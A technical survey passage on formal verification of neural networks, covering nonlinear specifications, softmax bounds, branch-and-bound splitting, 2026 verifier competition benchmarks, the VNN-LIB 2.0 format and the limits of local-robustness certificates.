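For digit sums, Qin and colleagues suspect that the products of probabilities loosen the relaxation, and their results with more digits support this. At radius 2/255, the gap grew from 4.2 points for two digits to 14.1 for three and 26.1 for four. At 6/255, it grew from 19.9 to 49.7 and 51.8. The two-digit figures here come from the paper's appendix. The table uses those from the main text, which differ even though both describe the same task and apparently the same network. Even without perturbation, only 72.6% of the two-digit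 sums and 53.3% of the four-digit sums met the threshold. Training for robustness may have left the network with spread-out probabilities, which raise the expected error even when it reads every digit correctly.

In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) tested whether the predicted sum of digits stays the same under perturbation. They bounded a digit classifier with intervals, then carried those bounds through the addition with either more intervals or an exact solver. Comparing the two isolates the error from relaxing the sum.

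| Digits added | Proved with intervals | Proved with exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

Relaxing the sum lowered the result by at most 1.64 points. But the radius was 0.001, about an eighth of 2/255, and chords and intervals lose little precision on such narrow ranges. In the worst case, the exact solver has to try every combination of lower and upper limits on the classifier's outputs. At radius 0.01 it couldn't finish a single five-digit sum in 72 hours, so nobody knows how much precision the intervals lose there.

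For the pendulum at radius 0.02, the convex relaxation proved the energy property for 70.00% of test points, and the grid search found no violation for 73.98%. The relaxation ran about ten times faster, and its speed advantage would grow with the number of coordinates. Qin and colleagues call the grid search exhaustive verification, but it can miss violations between grid points, so it gives only an upper limit on the true share, as an attack does. The perturbation set is a box in which the horizontal and vertical positions vary independently, so it includes states that a rigid pendulum can't reach. A bound over the whole box has to cover those states too.

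### Whether more verifiable models are better

Qin and colleagues also claim that verification can show which of two models is better when test accuracy can't. They trained two models, A and B, for each task and compared them on two of the three properties, but reported no comparison for the third, digit sums.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs: semantic property proved | 93.5% | 84.3% |
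| Photographs: local robustness proved | 24.61% at 8/255 | 39.25% at 2/255 |
| Pendulum: energy property proved at radius 0.06 | 64.16% | 34.53% |
| Pendulum: average error one step ahead | 0.072 | 0.054 |

The pendulum experiment gives better evidence. Model B had the lower one-step prediction error. The researchers then fed each model its own predictions for 200 steps, or 20 simulated seconds. Model A followed the true path closely and came to rest at the bottom, as a damped pendulum should, while model B kept swinging. Model A also had the higher verified share, so for these two models that measure was a better guide to long-term accuracy than the one-step error.

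Qin and colleagues trained model B only to predict the next state, but they also penalised model A for errors in energy and for any increase in energy. These penalties could have produced both the higher verified share and the better simulation. The comparison shows that penalising energy errors helped in this case, but not that a higher verified share predicts better behaviour among models trained the same way. The 200-step simulation also exposed model B's defect without any proof.

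For the photographs, the evidence is a few pictures of decision regions. The researchers blended three images of vehicles in varying proportions and coloured each blend by its predicted label. Model A labelled fewer of the blends as animals. Most of these blends lie far outside the perturbation sets in the proofs, and a few pictures can't show how often either model makes such mistakes. Here too, the models were trained differently, with a heavier penalty on A for failures of robustness.

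A high verified share also doesn't guarantee a useful model. A classifier that gives every label equal probability satisfies the semantic property everywhere, and a pendulum model that always predicts rest at the lowest point never predicts a gain in energy from any real state. Comparing verified shares makes sense only between models of similar accuracy, and Qin and colleagues say their models met this condition. A fair test would be to train many networks in the same way from different random starting weights and check whether the verified share predicts performance on the task.

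The paper's main text attributes its figures on tightness to pendulum model A, but they also seem to belong to a different model. Adding the 22.05-point gap to model A's verified share at radius 0.06 gives 86.21%, more than the 73.98% that passed at the smaller radius. That is impossible, because enlarging the perturbation set can't make a property true for more points. The same sum for model B is 56.58%, which is possible.

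### Linear ways to say that some mistakes matter more

A linear property can sometimes distinguish serious mistakes from harmless ones. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, give the verifier a table of costs, one for each pair of correct and wrong labels. An example counts as robust if the correct class provably beats every label with a nonzero cost. Each comparison is an ordinary linear margin, and the verifier skips labels with zero cost. In the three-class example above, y₁ − y₃ is at least 2, so a linear property is enough to guarantee that no perturbation can make the classifier choose the distant class.

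For training, they keep the ordinary loss and add a term that weights each proved margin by its cost:

log(1 + Σⱼ Cⱼ exp(−mⱼ)),

where mⱼ is the proved lower bound on the margin over class j and Cⱼ is the cost of that mistake. They report much lower cost-weighted error with about the same accuracy on unaltered images. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies the same kind of cost table to certificates from random noise.

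In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) allow confusion within groups of related labels. Their guarantee is that some set of top-scoring classes, all from one group, stays on top throughout the perturbation set. They prove it by comparing logits and using Lipschitz constants to bound how far the logits can move. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, the share of images with a correct and certified answer rose from 28.1% to 32.3%.

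Qin and colleagues use the same CIFAR-100 groups to motivate their semantic property, so a linear method can handle much of what they meant the property to cover. The linear versions ignore how probability is spread among the losing labels. This doesn't matter for a system that acts only on the top label, but a system that uses the probabilities themselves needs the nonlinear version.

The rise of only four points also suggests that allowing mistakes between related classes doesn't by itself make verification easy. The 93.5% for model A is probably due more to the lenient threshold, although the datasets, perturbation sets and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

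### Tighter bounds on the softmax

A verifier can multiply out the denominator when it only has to compare an average with a threshold. When the softmax is inside the network, as in attention, the verifier has to bound the fraction itself. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much precision the usual linear bounds lose.

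In this example, the difference between two logits ranges from −2 to 2. The table compares bounds, calculated from their formulas, on the first class's probability when the logits are equal and the true value is 0.5.

| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant over the whole range | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear, relaxing the exponential and then the reciprocal | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved, same two steps | 0.210 | 0.790 |
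| Curved, through the logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

At this point the linear upper bound is worse than a constant. The last row uses the logarithm of the probability, which is −log(1 + exp(t)) for a difference of t. This function curves downward, so its chord lies below it, and taking the exponential of the chord gives a convex lower bound on the probability. Wei and colleagues prove that the logarithmic upper bound is always tighter than the curved bound in the row above it. The logarithmic lower bound is guaranteed to be tighter only when there are two classes.

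Fast bound propagation needs linear functions, so the method also uses tangents to the curved bounds. On a medium-sized digit classifier with attention, this raised the share of images proved robust at radius 5/256 from 30.0% to 71.6%. The gain was much smaller on a transformer that classifies film reviews, from 45.0% to 47.2% at radius 0.1.

The gain from the curved bounds was also small when the softmax was the last step. Wei and colleagues bounded the worst average loss at radius 4/256 for ensembles of five networks that classified digits and averaged their probabilities. The curved bounds lowered the result from 0.726 to 0.690 but took about 92 seconds per image instead of 11. The loss on unaltered images was 0.105, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from the relaxed ReLUs or from real changes in the networks' output.

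Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, handle the last step exactly by maximizing, over a box of logits, a linear function of the softmax minus an affine function of the logits. The affine function comes from Lagrange multipliers that connect the output to the earlier layers. The calculation takes time proportional to 3ᵈ for d classes, which is manageable for ten classes (3¹⁰ = 59,049) but infeasible for a hundred.

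This method was developed for networks with random weights, which average their softmax probabilities over many draws of those weights. For these networks, even ordinary robustness is a nonlinear property, because the class with the highest average logit need not have the highest average probability. On one such digit classifier, at a perturbation radius of 0.025, the method raised the share of images proved robust from 60.2% to 74.6%.

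### Training for a nonlinear property

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, train classifiers to stay unsure about images that belong to none of their classes. The property is that no label's probability exceeds some limit anywhere in the perturbation set around such an image. It is nonlinear, but bounds on differences between logits are enough to prove it. If yₖ − yⱼ is at most uₖⱼ for every label j, then

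pₖ ≤ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−uₖⱼ), with uₖₖ = 0.

For example, if no two of ten logits can differ by more than 0.5, no label's probability can exceed 0.155.

The researchers used intervals to compute the differences and trained the network to keep them small around images from a collection of 50 million unrelated photographs. They measured success by the chance that a random image from the classifier's own task gets a higher confidence than a random outside image, where random guessing would score 50%. Before the comparison, an attacker alters the outside image to raise its confidence.

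A classifier trained on photographs of house numbers had a guaranteed score of 97.3% against outside images from CIFAR-100 at radius 0.03. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% after ordinary training. A CIFAR-10 classifier also kept its accuracy, at 90.1%, but its guaranteed score against CIFAR-100 images was only 42.3% at radius 0.01. The two sets contain similar photographs, which makes it hard for a network to give low confidence on one while classifying the other correctly.

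Accuracy fell only slightly, whereas certified training for local robustness lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 12 points or more even at radius 2/255. This is probably because the property restricts the network only around images it doesn't have to classify. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) also reports guarantees of this kind with almost no loss of accuracy.

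Researchers have since trained neural controllers for stability, a property much like the pendulum's. A controller is stable if an energy-like quantity, called a Lyapunov function, falls at every step until the system reaches its target. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using the verifier for control, cites work from 2024 that combines certified training with branch and bound to produce such controllers.

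## Nonlinear properties written as extra network layers

Linear specifications are less narrow than they look, because a user can choose where the network ends. Suppose the property to prove is F(x, y) ≤ 0, where y = f(x) is the network's output and F is nonlinear. The user can append layers that compute F and verify the longer network

G(x) = F(x, f(x)).

G has a single output, so the property becomes G(x) ≤ 0, a linear specification with c = 1 and d = 0. The layers of maxima that Bunel and colleagues use for "and" and "or" are a special case. Shi and colleagues define verification as proving the sign of one function that combines the network with its specification.

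Writing nonlinear properties as extra network layers addresses much of Qin and colleagues' complaint about linear specifications, and several competition benchmarks already use this method. It doesn't make the proof easier, because the verifier still has to bound the squares, exponentials or sines in F, which are now inside the network.

### The pendulum's energy as two squares

Qin and colleagues' energy property says that a network predicting a pendulum's next state must not predict a gain in energy. Three additions to the network are enough to encode it:

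1. A skip connection carries the input (w, h, ω) past the network and joins it to the prediction (w′, h′, ω′).
2. One layer squares ω and ω′ and passes h and h′ on unchanged.
3. An affine layer computes mg(h′ − h) + ½mL²(ω′² − ω²).

The two squares are the only new nonlinear operations. The semantic property for classifiers is just as short, with one layer that takes the exponential of each logit and an affine layer that sums the exponentials with weights dⱼ − τ. The same construction works for any F that can be computed by a fixed, finite sequence of operations, provided the verifier has a relaxation for each operation.

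How well it works depends on those relaxations. In the simplified pendulum example, height doesn't matter, the network predicts ω′ = 0.9ω, and G = ω′² − ω². For ω in [1, 2], the true maximum of G is −0.19. Interval bounds are too loose to be useful here because they bound the two squares separately, which allows G to reach 3.24 − 1 = 2.24.

Linear bounds do better because both squares lead back to the same ω. The chord above ω′² is 2.43ω − 1.62. Below ω², any tangent will do, and the tangent at the point t is 2tω − t². Touching the curve in the middle of the range, at t = 1.5, gives

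G ≤ 0.63 − 0.57ω,

which is 0.06 at ω = 1, so the proof fails. At t = 1.215 the two slopes cancel and the bound is −0.14 everywhere. An optimiser can search for this point in the same way that α-CROWN searches for slopes. The result equals the bound from the convex program that Qin and colleagues use, so in this example the encoding loses nothing.

Sines are harder to bound with lines than squares are. A chord and a tangent enclose a sine curve where it bends only one way, as they do for a square. But if the input can range over many periods, no pair of lines bounds the sine much more tightly than the constants −1 and 1.

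### Splitting a curve

Most branch-and-bound methods were designed for ReLUs, which have an obvious split point at zero. GenBaB, by Shi and colleagues, extends the procedure to other functions and is now part of α,β-CROWN. It takes a neuron with range [l, u] that feeds a nonlinear operation, chooses a point p, and creates separate subproblems for [l, p] and [p, u].

For ω in [1, 3], the prediction ω′ lies in [0.9, 2.7]. The best bound on the simplified pendulum is then 0.19, so the proof fails without a split. Splitting ω′ at 1.8 gives a bound of −0.14 for the lower half and −0.76 for the upper half, which completes the proof. Splitting ω at 2 while keeping the old range for ω′ would not help, because the error comes from using a chord as the upper bound on ω′².

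GenBaB therefore has to choose both a neuron and the point at which to split it. It chooses the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines over the two pieces. For a sine on [0, π], the tightest lines are the constants 0 and 1, with an area of 3.14 between them. Splitting at π/2 reduces the total to 0.65. The midpoint can be a poor choice. For a ReLU with input range [−2, 18], splitting at the midpoint, 8, leaves the bend inside one piece, while splitting at 0 removes all the error.

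Optimising the point at every split would be slow, so GenBaB does it in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores the answers in a table. During the search it looks up the nearest range. Building the table took 49 seconds for sigmoid networks and about 12 minutes for LSTMs and vision transformers, and each model needs only one table.

To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the bound that each candidate split would give. It recomputes the linear bounds only for operations that take the neuron as a direct input. It then computes the estimate by replacing the neuron with a linear function of the network's input, using the function it saved during the first bounding pass. This also works when one neuron feeds several operations. In an LSTM, for example, the same value can enter both a product and a tanh, and one split tightens the bounds on both.

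Splitting no longer guarantees an answer, because a piece of a parabola is still curved, whereas both pieces of a split ReLU are straight. Suppose ω ranges over [0, 1]. The property holds, with G equal to 0 when the pendulum is at rest. On the piece where ω′ lies in [0, v], the chord gives the bound 0.9vω − ω², whose maximum is about 0.2v². This is positive however small v is, so the search never ends. If the user accepts a tolerance, such as G ≤ 0.001, any v up to 0.07 is small enough.

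### How much the general splits add

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mostly on local robustness for CIFAR-10 images at radius 1/255, allowing 300 seconds per image. They first removed images that plain CROWN could verify or for which PGD found a counterexample. The table shows how many of the remaining properties each version proved. The last row is for an electricity network and excludes one refuted property.

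| Network | Properties | No splits | Splits on ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 4 | no ReLUs | 60 |
| Sine, 4 layers of 500 | 100 | 4 | no ReLUs | 22 |
| GeLU, 4 layers of 100 | 100 | 44 | no ReLUs | 82 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 100 | 6 | no ReLUs | 10 |
| LSTM, 64 hidden neurons | 100 | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
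| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| AC power flow | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 |

Most of the large gain on the smaller sine network came from a new rule for choosing which neuron to split. A basic version, which used a generalised BaBSR rule and always split in the middle, proved 9 properties. The new rule raised this to 56, and the table of splitting points raised it to 60.

Splitting the curved operations helps less in the last three rows. These networks also contain ReLUs, and splitting only the ReLUs achieves almost the same result. On power flow, the one benchmark here with a nonlinear property, splitting the curved operations added one proof. Shi and colleagues did not test Qin and colleagues' three properties, so the results don't show how much splitting would narrow the gaps for those properties.

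### Four engineering benchmarks

Some benchmarks in the annual verifier competition include a property, or a model of a physical system, as part of the network. The table shows how many instances each of four tools solved in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. Both proofs and counterexamples count as solved.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
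| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| ml4acopf (power flow) | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 19 |
| lsnc_relu (controller stability) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 9 |
| Nonlinear adaptive cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 19 |

LinearizeNN is the easiest case. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generator network produces the images, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The designers had approximated this controller with a set of linear models, and the property is that the controller's output y stays close to the local model:

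Ax + b + lower error ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + upper error.

Both inequalities are linear, but they compare the output with the input, which the competition's file format didn't allow. The proposers therefore added a skip connection and one linear layer. The linear layer needs no relaxation, so the encoding adds no error. Nine of the twelve tools with results on this benchmark solved every instance, although one of the nine, SobolBox, bases its claimed proofs on sampling.

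The ml4acopf benchmark applies this approach to AC optimal power flow, the problem of deciding how much each power plant should generate to meet demand without exceeding the grid's limits. A ReLU network predicts a solution from the demand at each location, and further layers compute how much that solution violates the constraints. Power must balance at every junction, and line flows, generator output and voltages must stay within limits. The added layers use squares, sigmoids, sines and cosines. The benchmark's proposers put these calculations in the network because the specification format had no trigonometric functions.

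Each property requires the worst violation to stay below a tolerance when demand varies around a level with a known valid solution. The networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and 22 to 402 inputs, which makes them far larger than Qin and colleagues' 120-parameter pendulum model. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties and refuted six. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved 17. The proposers tuned the demand range and the tolerance so that a simple PGD attack would not easily find a violation, and they concede that the perturbation doesn't exactly match physical laws. The results show that current tools can handle these formulas, but provide weaker evidence about the safety of a real grid.

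A proof of controller stability has almost the same structure as the energy property. Let V be the controller's Lyapunov function, which should fall at every step. The combined network takes a state x, computes the controller's action, applies the equations of motion to get the next state x′, and outputs V(x′) − V(x). In lsnc_relu, the system is a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each instance covers a ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A ring with c₁ > 0 excludes the target, where V cannot fall any further and splitting could have the same problem as it does for the pendulum at rest.

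The whole network has just 275 parameters, yet only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of its properties, 68 each. The proposers had also removed the hardest part, the real equations for the drone's motion, by replacing them with a small ReLU network trained to imitate that motion, so the benchmark contains no sines or cosines. A proof therefore establishes stability only for the imitation. Extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

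Ladner and colleagues publish results for the cruise-control benchmark but don't describe the network or the property. The benchmark's proposers supplied the specification only in the new version of the file format, which allows products of variables, so the nonlinear condition is probably in the specification file and not in added layers. If so, the result is encouraging, because three tools solved at least 49 of the 50 instances within about 100 seconds each.

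### Objections to merged networks

A competition instance stores the network and the property in separate files. The network is usually in ONNX, a common format for trained models, and the property is in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input array and one output array. For anything else, users had to build a merged ONNX file first.

Roy and colleagues, who developed the theory behind version 2.0, raise two objections to this practice. The first is that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network. If a property compares two runs, for example, the merged file contains the network twice, and the verifier may not recognise the copies as identical. This objection matters little for the energy property, which concerns a single run.

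Their second objection is that the user verifies a different file from the one the system runs. This seems manageable if the only change is added property layers, because the original weights stay the same and a simple program could confirm that removing the new layers gives back the deployed network. A mistake in the added layers is more worrying, because a sign error in the energy formula, for example, would lead the verifier to produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

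The gap can be much wider when the real system doesn't fit the format at all. For example, a learned database index can use a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction selects the next. The nn4sys benchmark replaces this tree with one larger network trained to do the same job, because the switch between networks was inconvenient or impossible for verifiers to handle. A proof about the larger network doesn't directly apply to the original tree.

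### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version that December. A specification now begins by declaring each network, with the names, shapes and number types of its inputs and outputs. The main additions are:

- several networks in one query, which the user can mark as identical or as having the same structure with different weights, so that the verifier can share bounds
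- networks with several inputs or outputs, such as an image together with data about it
- constraints on values inside the network, as well as on its inputs and outputs
- a special type, "real", that explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding
- a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning for every query, both of which Roy and colleagues wrote out in the proof assistant Agda.

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and tools came to accept incompatible variants of the language. The formal grammar resolves this problem. Accounts of what version 1.0 could express also differ. Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic, while Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not specify linear arithmetic constraints.

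In version 2.0, a user can write the energy property without touching the network. The query describes a counterexample, with numbers in place of the constants:

mg·h′ + ½mL²·ω′·ω′ > mg·h + ½mL²·ω·ω.

The grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it can express any polynomial condition. It has no division, exponentials or trigonometric functions, so the power-flow constraints still need added layers, as does a property of softmax probabilities if the network outputs only logits. If the deployed network already ends in a softmax, the probabilities are ordinary outputs, and Qin and colleagues' semantic property is a linear specification on them. Their expected error for a sum of digits is then a polynomial in the probabilities from several runs, which version 2.0 can also express.

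A tool may not be able to check every property that the standard can express. The standard lets verifiers report which features they support, so a developer can adopt the format without handling products or multiple networks. In 2026 every regular benchmark came in both versions of the format, and tools fell back to the old one when they didn't support a construct. Four benchmarks in the extended track came only in version 2.0, and two to five tools solved instances on each.

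### What remains of the limit

A user who can add layers can write any property of a single run as a linear specification, provided the property has an explicit formula built from supported operations. The power-flow results show that verifiers can prove such properties on networks of useful size. The restriction to linear specifications now comes more from habit and file formats than from mathematics.

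The remaining difficulty is bounding the formula tightly. For the pendulum at rest, the verifier bounds ω′² and ω² separately and never finishes, although substituting ω′ = 0.9ω reduces the expression to −0.19ω², which is never positive. Equivalent formulas can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to prove, as can networks that compute the same function.

Akinwande and colleagues avoid some of this error for equations of motion by relaxing a larger piece of the formula at once. They start with upper and lower bounds on a function at grid points. For any chosen slopes, they shift one plane up until it lies above all the upper values and another down until it lies below all the lower ones. The planes also enclose the function between grid points, because the original bounds are linear on each small cell. If the enclosure is too loose, the verifier splits the grid and fits new planes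 to each part. The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten points per variable, a function of two variables needs 100 points and a function of six needs a million. The method therefore suits equations of motion whose terms each involve a few variables, but not a softmax over a thousand classes.

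## Whether an unchanged answer near one example is the right requirement

Local robustness assumes that every input in the ball should have the same label as the example at the centre. If any of them should have a different label, a valid proof of robustness guarantees that the classifier misclassifies at least one input in the ball.

### Digits that change class inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST by looking for images that lie within the permitted radius of a test digit but that people read as a different digit. They call these invariance-based adversarial examples, because the classifier errs by keeping its answer.

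Their program slightly rotates and shifts training images of other classes, picks the one closest to the test image, and moves the test image towards it within the radius. It produced 100 altered images for each radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, in an editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new digit.

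| ℓ∞ radius | New label, images altered by the program | New label, images altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The researchers then ran a classifier from 2019 whose certified accuracy at radius 0.4 was 87%. On the program's 100 images, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proofs were correct, since the classifier kept its answer throughout the ball, including at points where the digit had become another digit.

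If the sample is typical, at least 21% of test digits can be changed into a recognisably different digit within radius 0.3. A classifier that always agreed with people would fail local robustness on all of them, so its certified accuracy could not exceed about 79%. Certified training has reached 94% at this radius, and the uncertainty from a sample of 100, about 8 points, is too small to explain the difference. At radius 0.4, the images altered by hand imply a maximum of about 12%.

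Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain how a classifier can be robust to such large changes and still do well on the test set. The model reduces to two numbers per input. The number x₁ is either 1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the correct label. The number x₂ is either 1 or −1, and in the collected data its sign matches the label 99% of the time. A classifier that looks only at x₂ has 99% accuracy and keeps it under any perturbation smaller than 1. But a perturbation slightly larger than 1/2 can reverse the sign of x₁, and with it the correct label. They suggest that the number of bright pixels may be a feature like x₂ in MNIST, since it predicts the digit 8 fairly well there and still does so under perturbations of 0.4.

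### Whether a smaller radius solves the problem

For certificates, the study largely discredits the choice of radius and leaves the method intact, and Tramèr and colleagues themselves call for choosing radii more carefully. The usual radii for photographs are smaller than those in their examples of perturbations that change an image's meaning. On CIFAR-10, they cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, while most certificates use 2/255 or 8/255. On ImageNet, a pattern of size 16/255 can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain.

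Using a smaller radius does not fix the problem with the distance itself. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change of ℓ₂ length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. No single radius handles both images correctly, because a classifier can meet the requirement at a radius below 19 and still misclassify the noisy goldfinch, but above 19 it can meet the requirement only by labelling the pineapple a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as the classification task, because giving each input the label of its nearest neighbour under that distance would solve the task.

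They also found that adversarial training at small radii, even below 0.1, makes classifiers agree less often with people's labels for the altered images. This is evidence of a side effect of training and doesn't contradict a certificate at radius 0.1, which doesn't cover images altered by 0.3. The comparison at radius 0.3 also seems to rest on only 21 images. An undefended classifier labelled 33% of them as people did, while an adversarially trained one matched people's labels on none.

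Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits during training improved agreement with people, but classifiers trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of adversarial example when training uses them together rather than one after the other. The paper relies on human labels because it finds that the program used in earlier work mislabels the images it generates. The agreement figures above already use human labels.

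### The case for local robustness

Specifying local robustness requires no knowledge of the subject matter. A user supplies an example and a radius, and the same definition works for digits, road signs and malware. Defining what makes an image a cat, by contrast, would require solving the problem that machine learning was meant to avoid.

An unchanged answer near an example is also a necessary condition in many uses. If two images look identical to people, a classifier that gives them different labels must be wrong about at least one, so a counterexample at a small radius shows a defect. A proof that the answer doesn't change is weaker evidence of quality, because a classifier that gives every image the same label also passes. Certified accuracy partly corrects for this.

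### Describing a class by its neurons

A ball around one handwritten 3 contains almost no other real 3s. Two people put ink in different places, so their digits usually differ at some pixel by nearly the full range of brightness. A proof about one test image therefore rarely covers the next image the system receives. A user can run the verifier again on the new image, but this takes time and shows only that the answer is stable near that image.

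*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds on a 2023 proposal to replace the ball with a neural activation pattern. The pattern assigns each hidden neuron one of three states: 0 if its output must be zero, 1 if it must be positive, and * if it can be either. The specification requires every input that matches the pattern to get a particular label. A pattern that fixes every neuron corresponds to one fully split case in branch and bound.

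The small network from the earlier sections shows why fewer fixed neurons can be better. If its input set is widened so that x₁ ranges over [−2, 2] and x₂ over [−1, 1], class 1 wins only where x₁ is below 1.25. The pattern (0, 0), with both neurons off, makes y₂ zero and proves class 1 on 46% of the region where it wins. The pattern (0, *) fixes only the first neuron. It requires x₁ ≤ −x₂, so h₂ is at most 2, which is below 2.5. This proves class 1 on 62% of the same region. The pattern (*, *) covers the whole input set and the proof fails, so (0, *) is minimal. By symmetry, (*, 0) is minimal too.

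The basic algorithm of Geng and colleagues starts with a pattern that fixes as many neurons as possible. It changes one neuron's state to *, uses Marabou to check whether the proof still succeeds, and keeps the change if it does. Faster versions use random sampling or adversarial examples to guess which neurons matter.

They illustrate the gain on a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that chooses among five advisories. In one slice of the input space, the figures give the share of the "weak left" region that each specification covers:

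| Specification | Share of the region |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Patterns from the same points and their neighbourhoods | 7.64% |
| One pattern common to the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern common to the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same, with unnecessary neurons freed | 32.43% |

Most of the improvement comes from learning the pattern from more data, and even the best pattern covers only a third of the region. The researchers also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, but no verifier could check them.

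These patterns probably don't mean much to a user. A pattern refers to the neurons of one particular network, so nobody can write it down before training, and retraining makes it obsolete. Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering a whole class would be a machine-checkable definition of that class, but the definition would include the network's mistakes. If a user already has an input, running the network shows which label it assigns as surely as the proof does.

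The patterns could still help a verifier prove results over larger regions. If it checks only the inputs in a ball that match a pattern, it can use a larger ball, and Geng and colleagues report extending the verifiable bound by several orders of magnitude. They also suggest that matching a pattern may be an empirical sign of a confident prediction. Whether matching inputs are also more likely to be classified correctly has to be tested on data, because a proof cannot settle it.

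### Perturbations from geometry and from generators

Many changes that matter in practice, such as a camera turning or a writer slanting a digit, are not described by balls in pixel space. A user can handle such changes by putting extra layers in front of the network, much as the previous section put layers after it. For rotation, the new layers compute the rotated image from an angle θ. The perturbation set is then an interval of angles, so the verifier has only one input to split.

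A rotated point shows the advantage of this approach over a box. Suppose the input to the small network is a point at distance 1.6 from the origin, at any angle from 45° to 90°. On this arc, y₂ equals x₁ + x₂, which reaches its maximum of 2.26 at 45°, so class 1 always has the higher score. The smallest box around the arc also contains the corner (1.13, 1.6), where y₂ is 2.73 and class 2 has the higher score. No rotation reaches that corner, so this counterexample cannot occur in practice.

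The MetaRoom benchmark in the 2026 competition uses boxes of this kind. Its networks recognise objects in a room while the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues explain that the proposers projected a dense three-dimensional scan of the room into images and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The certificates also hold only if the scan and the projection match what a real camera would see, so they don't cover a change in lighting or a moved chair.

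When a change has no formula, a generative network can learn it from data. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, the generator takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers that describes how to shear it. The perturbation set contains every image the generator produces from lists in a small ball. Six tools solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for eight.

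Such a proof covers generated images, and it extends to real ones only as far as the generator reproduces them. It doesn't apply, for example, to real digits slanted in ways that the generator never learned. If the generator distorts a digit until people read it as another, the relabelling problem returns.

Another benchmark uses no labels. One network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the given distance. α,β-CROWN proved this for eight of the 21 instances and refuted it for 12. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent with each other, but both could still be wrong about real roads.

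### Properties that compare two runs

Seshia and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, survey many kinds of requirement, including robustness, monotonicity and fairness. One way to order them is by how many runs of a network a counterexample needs. Local robustness needs one, because the example at the centre is fixed. The pendulum's energy property also needs one. Relational properties need two or more:

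- **Global robustness:** for any two inputs in a region that differ by at most ε in each coordinate, a given output differs by at most δ.
- **Monotonicity:** raising a particular input never lowers the output. A program that estimates the size of a database query's result should satisfy this when the query becomes broader.
- **Fairness:** two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, get the same decision.
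- **Equivalence:** two networks, such as an original and a compressed copy, give nearly the same output on every input in a region.

Global robustness limits how much a network's numerical output can change between nearby inputs, because a limit on label changes would be too strict. If a classifier uses two labels within a connected region, some inputs with different labels are arbitrarily close together. Requiring every close pair to share a label would therefore force the classifier to give the whole region one label.

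The standard way to verify a relational property is to build a product network, which contains two copies of the original network and subtracts one copy's output from the other's. Global robustness then becomes two linear inequalities on that difference, so relational properties can also be written as linear specifications. As with the energy property, the difficulty is in obtaining useful bounds.

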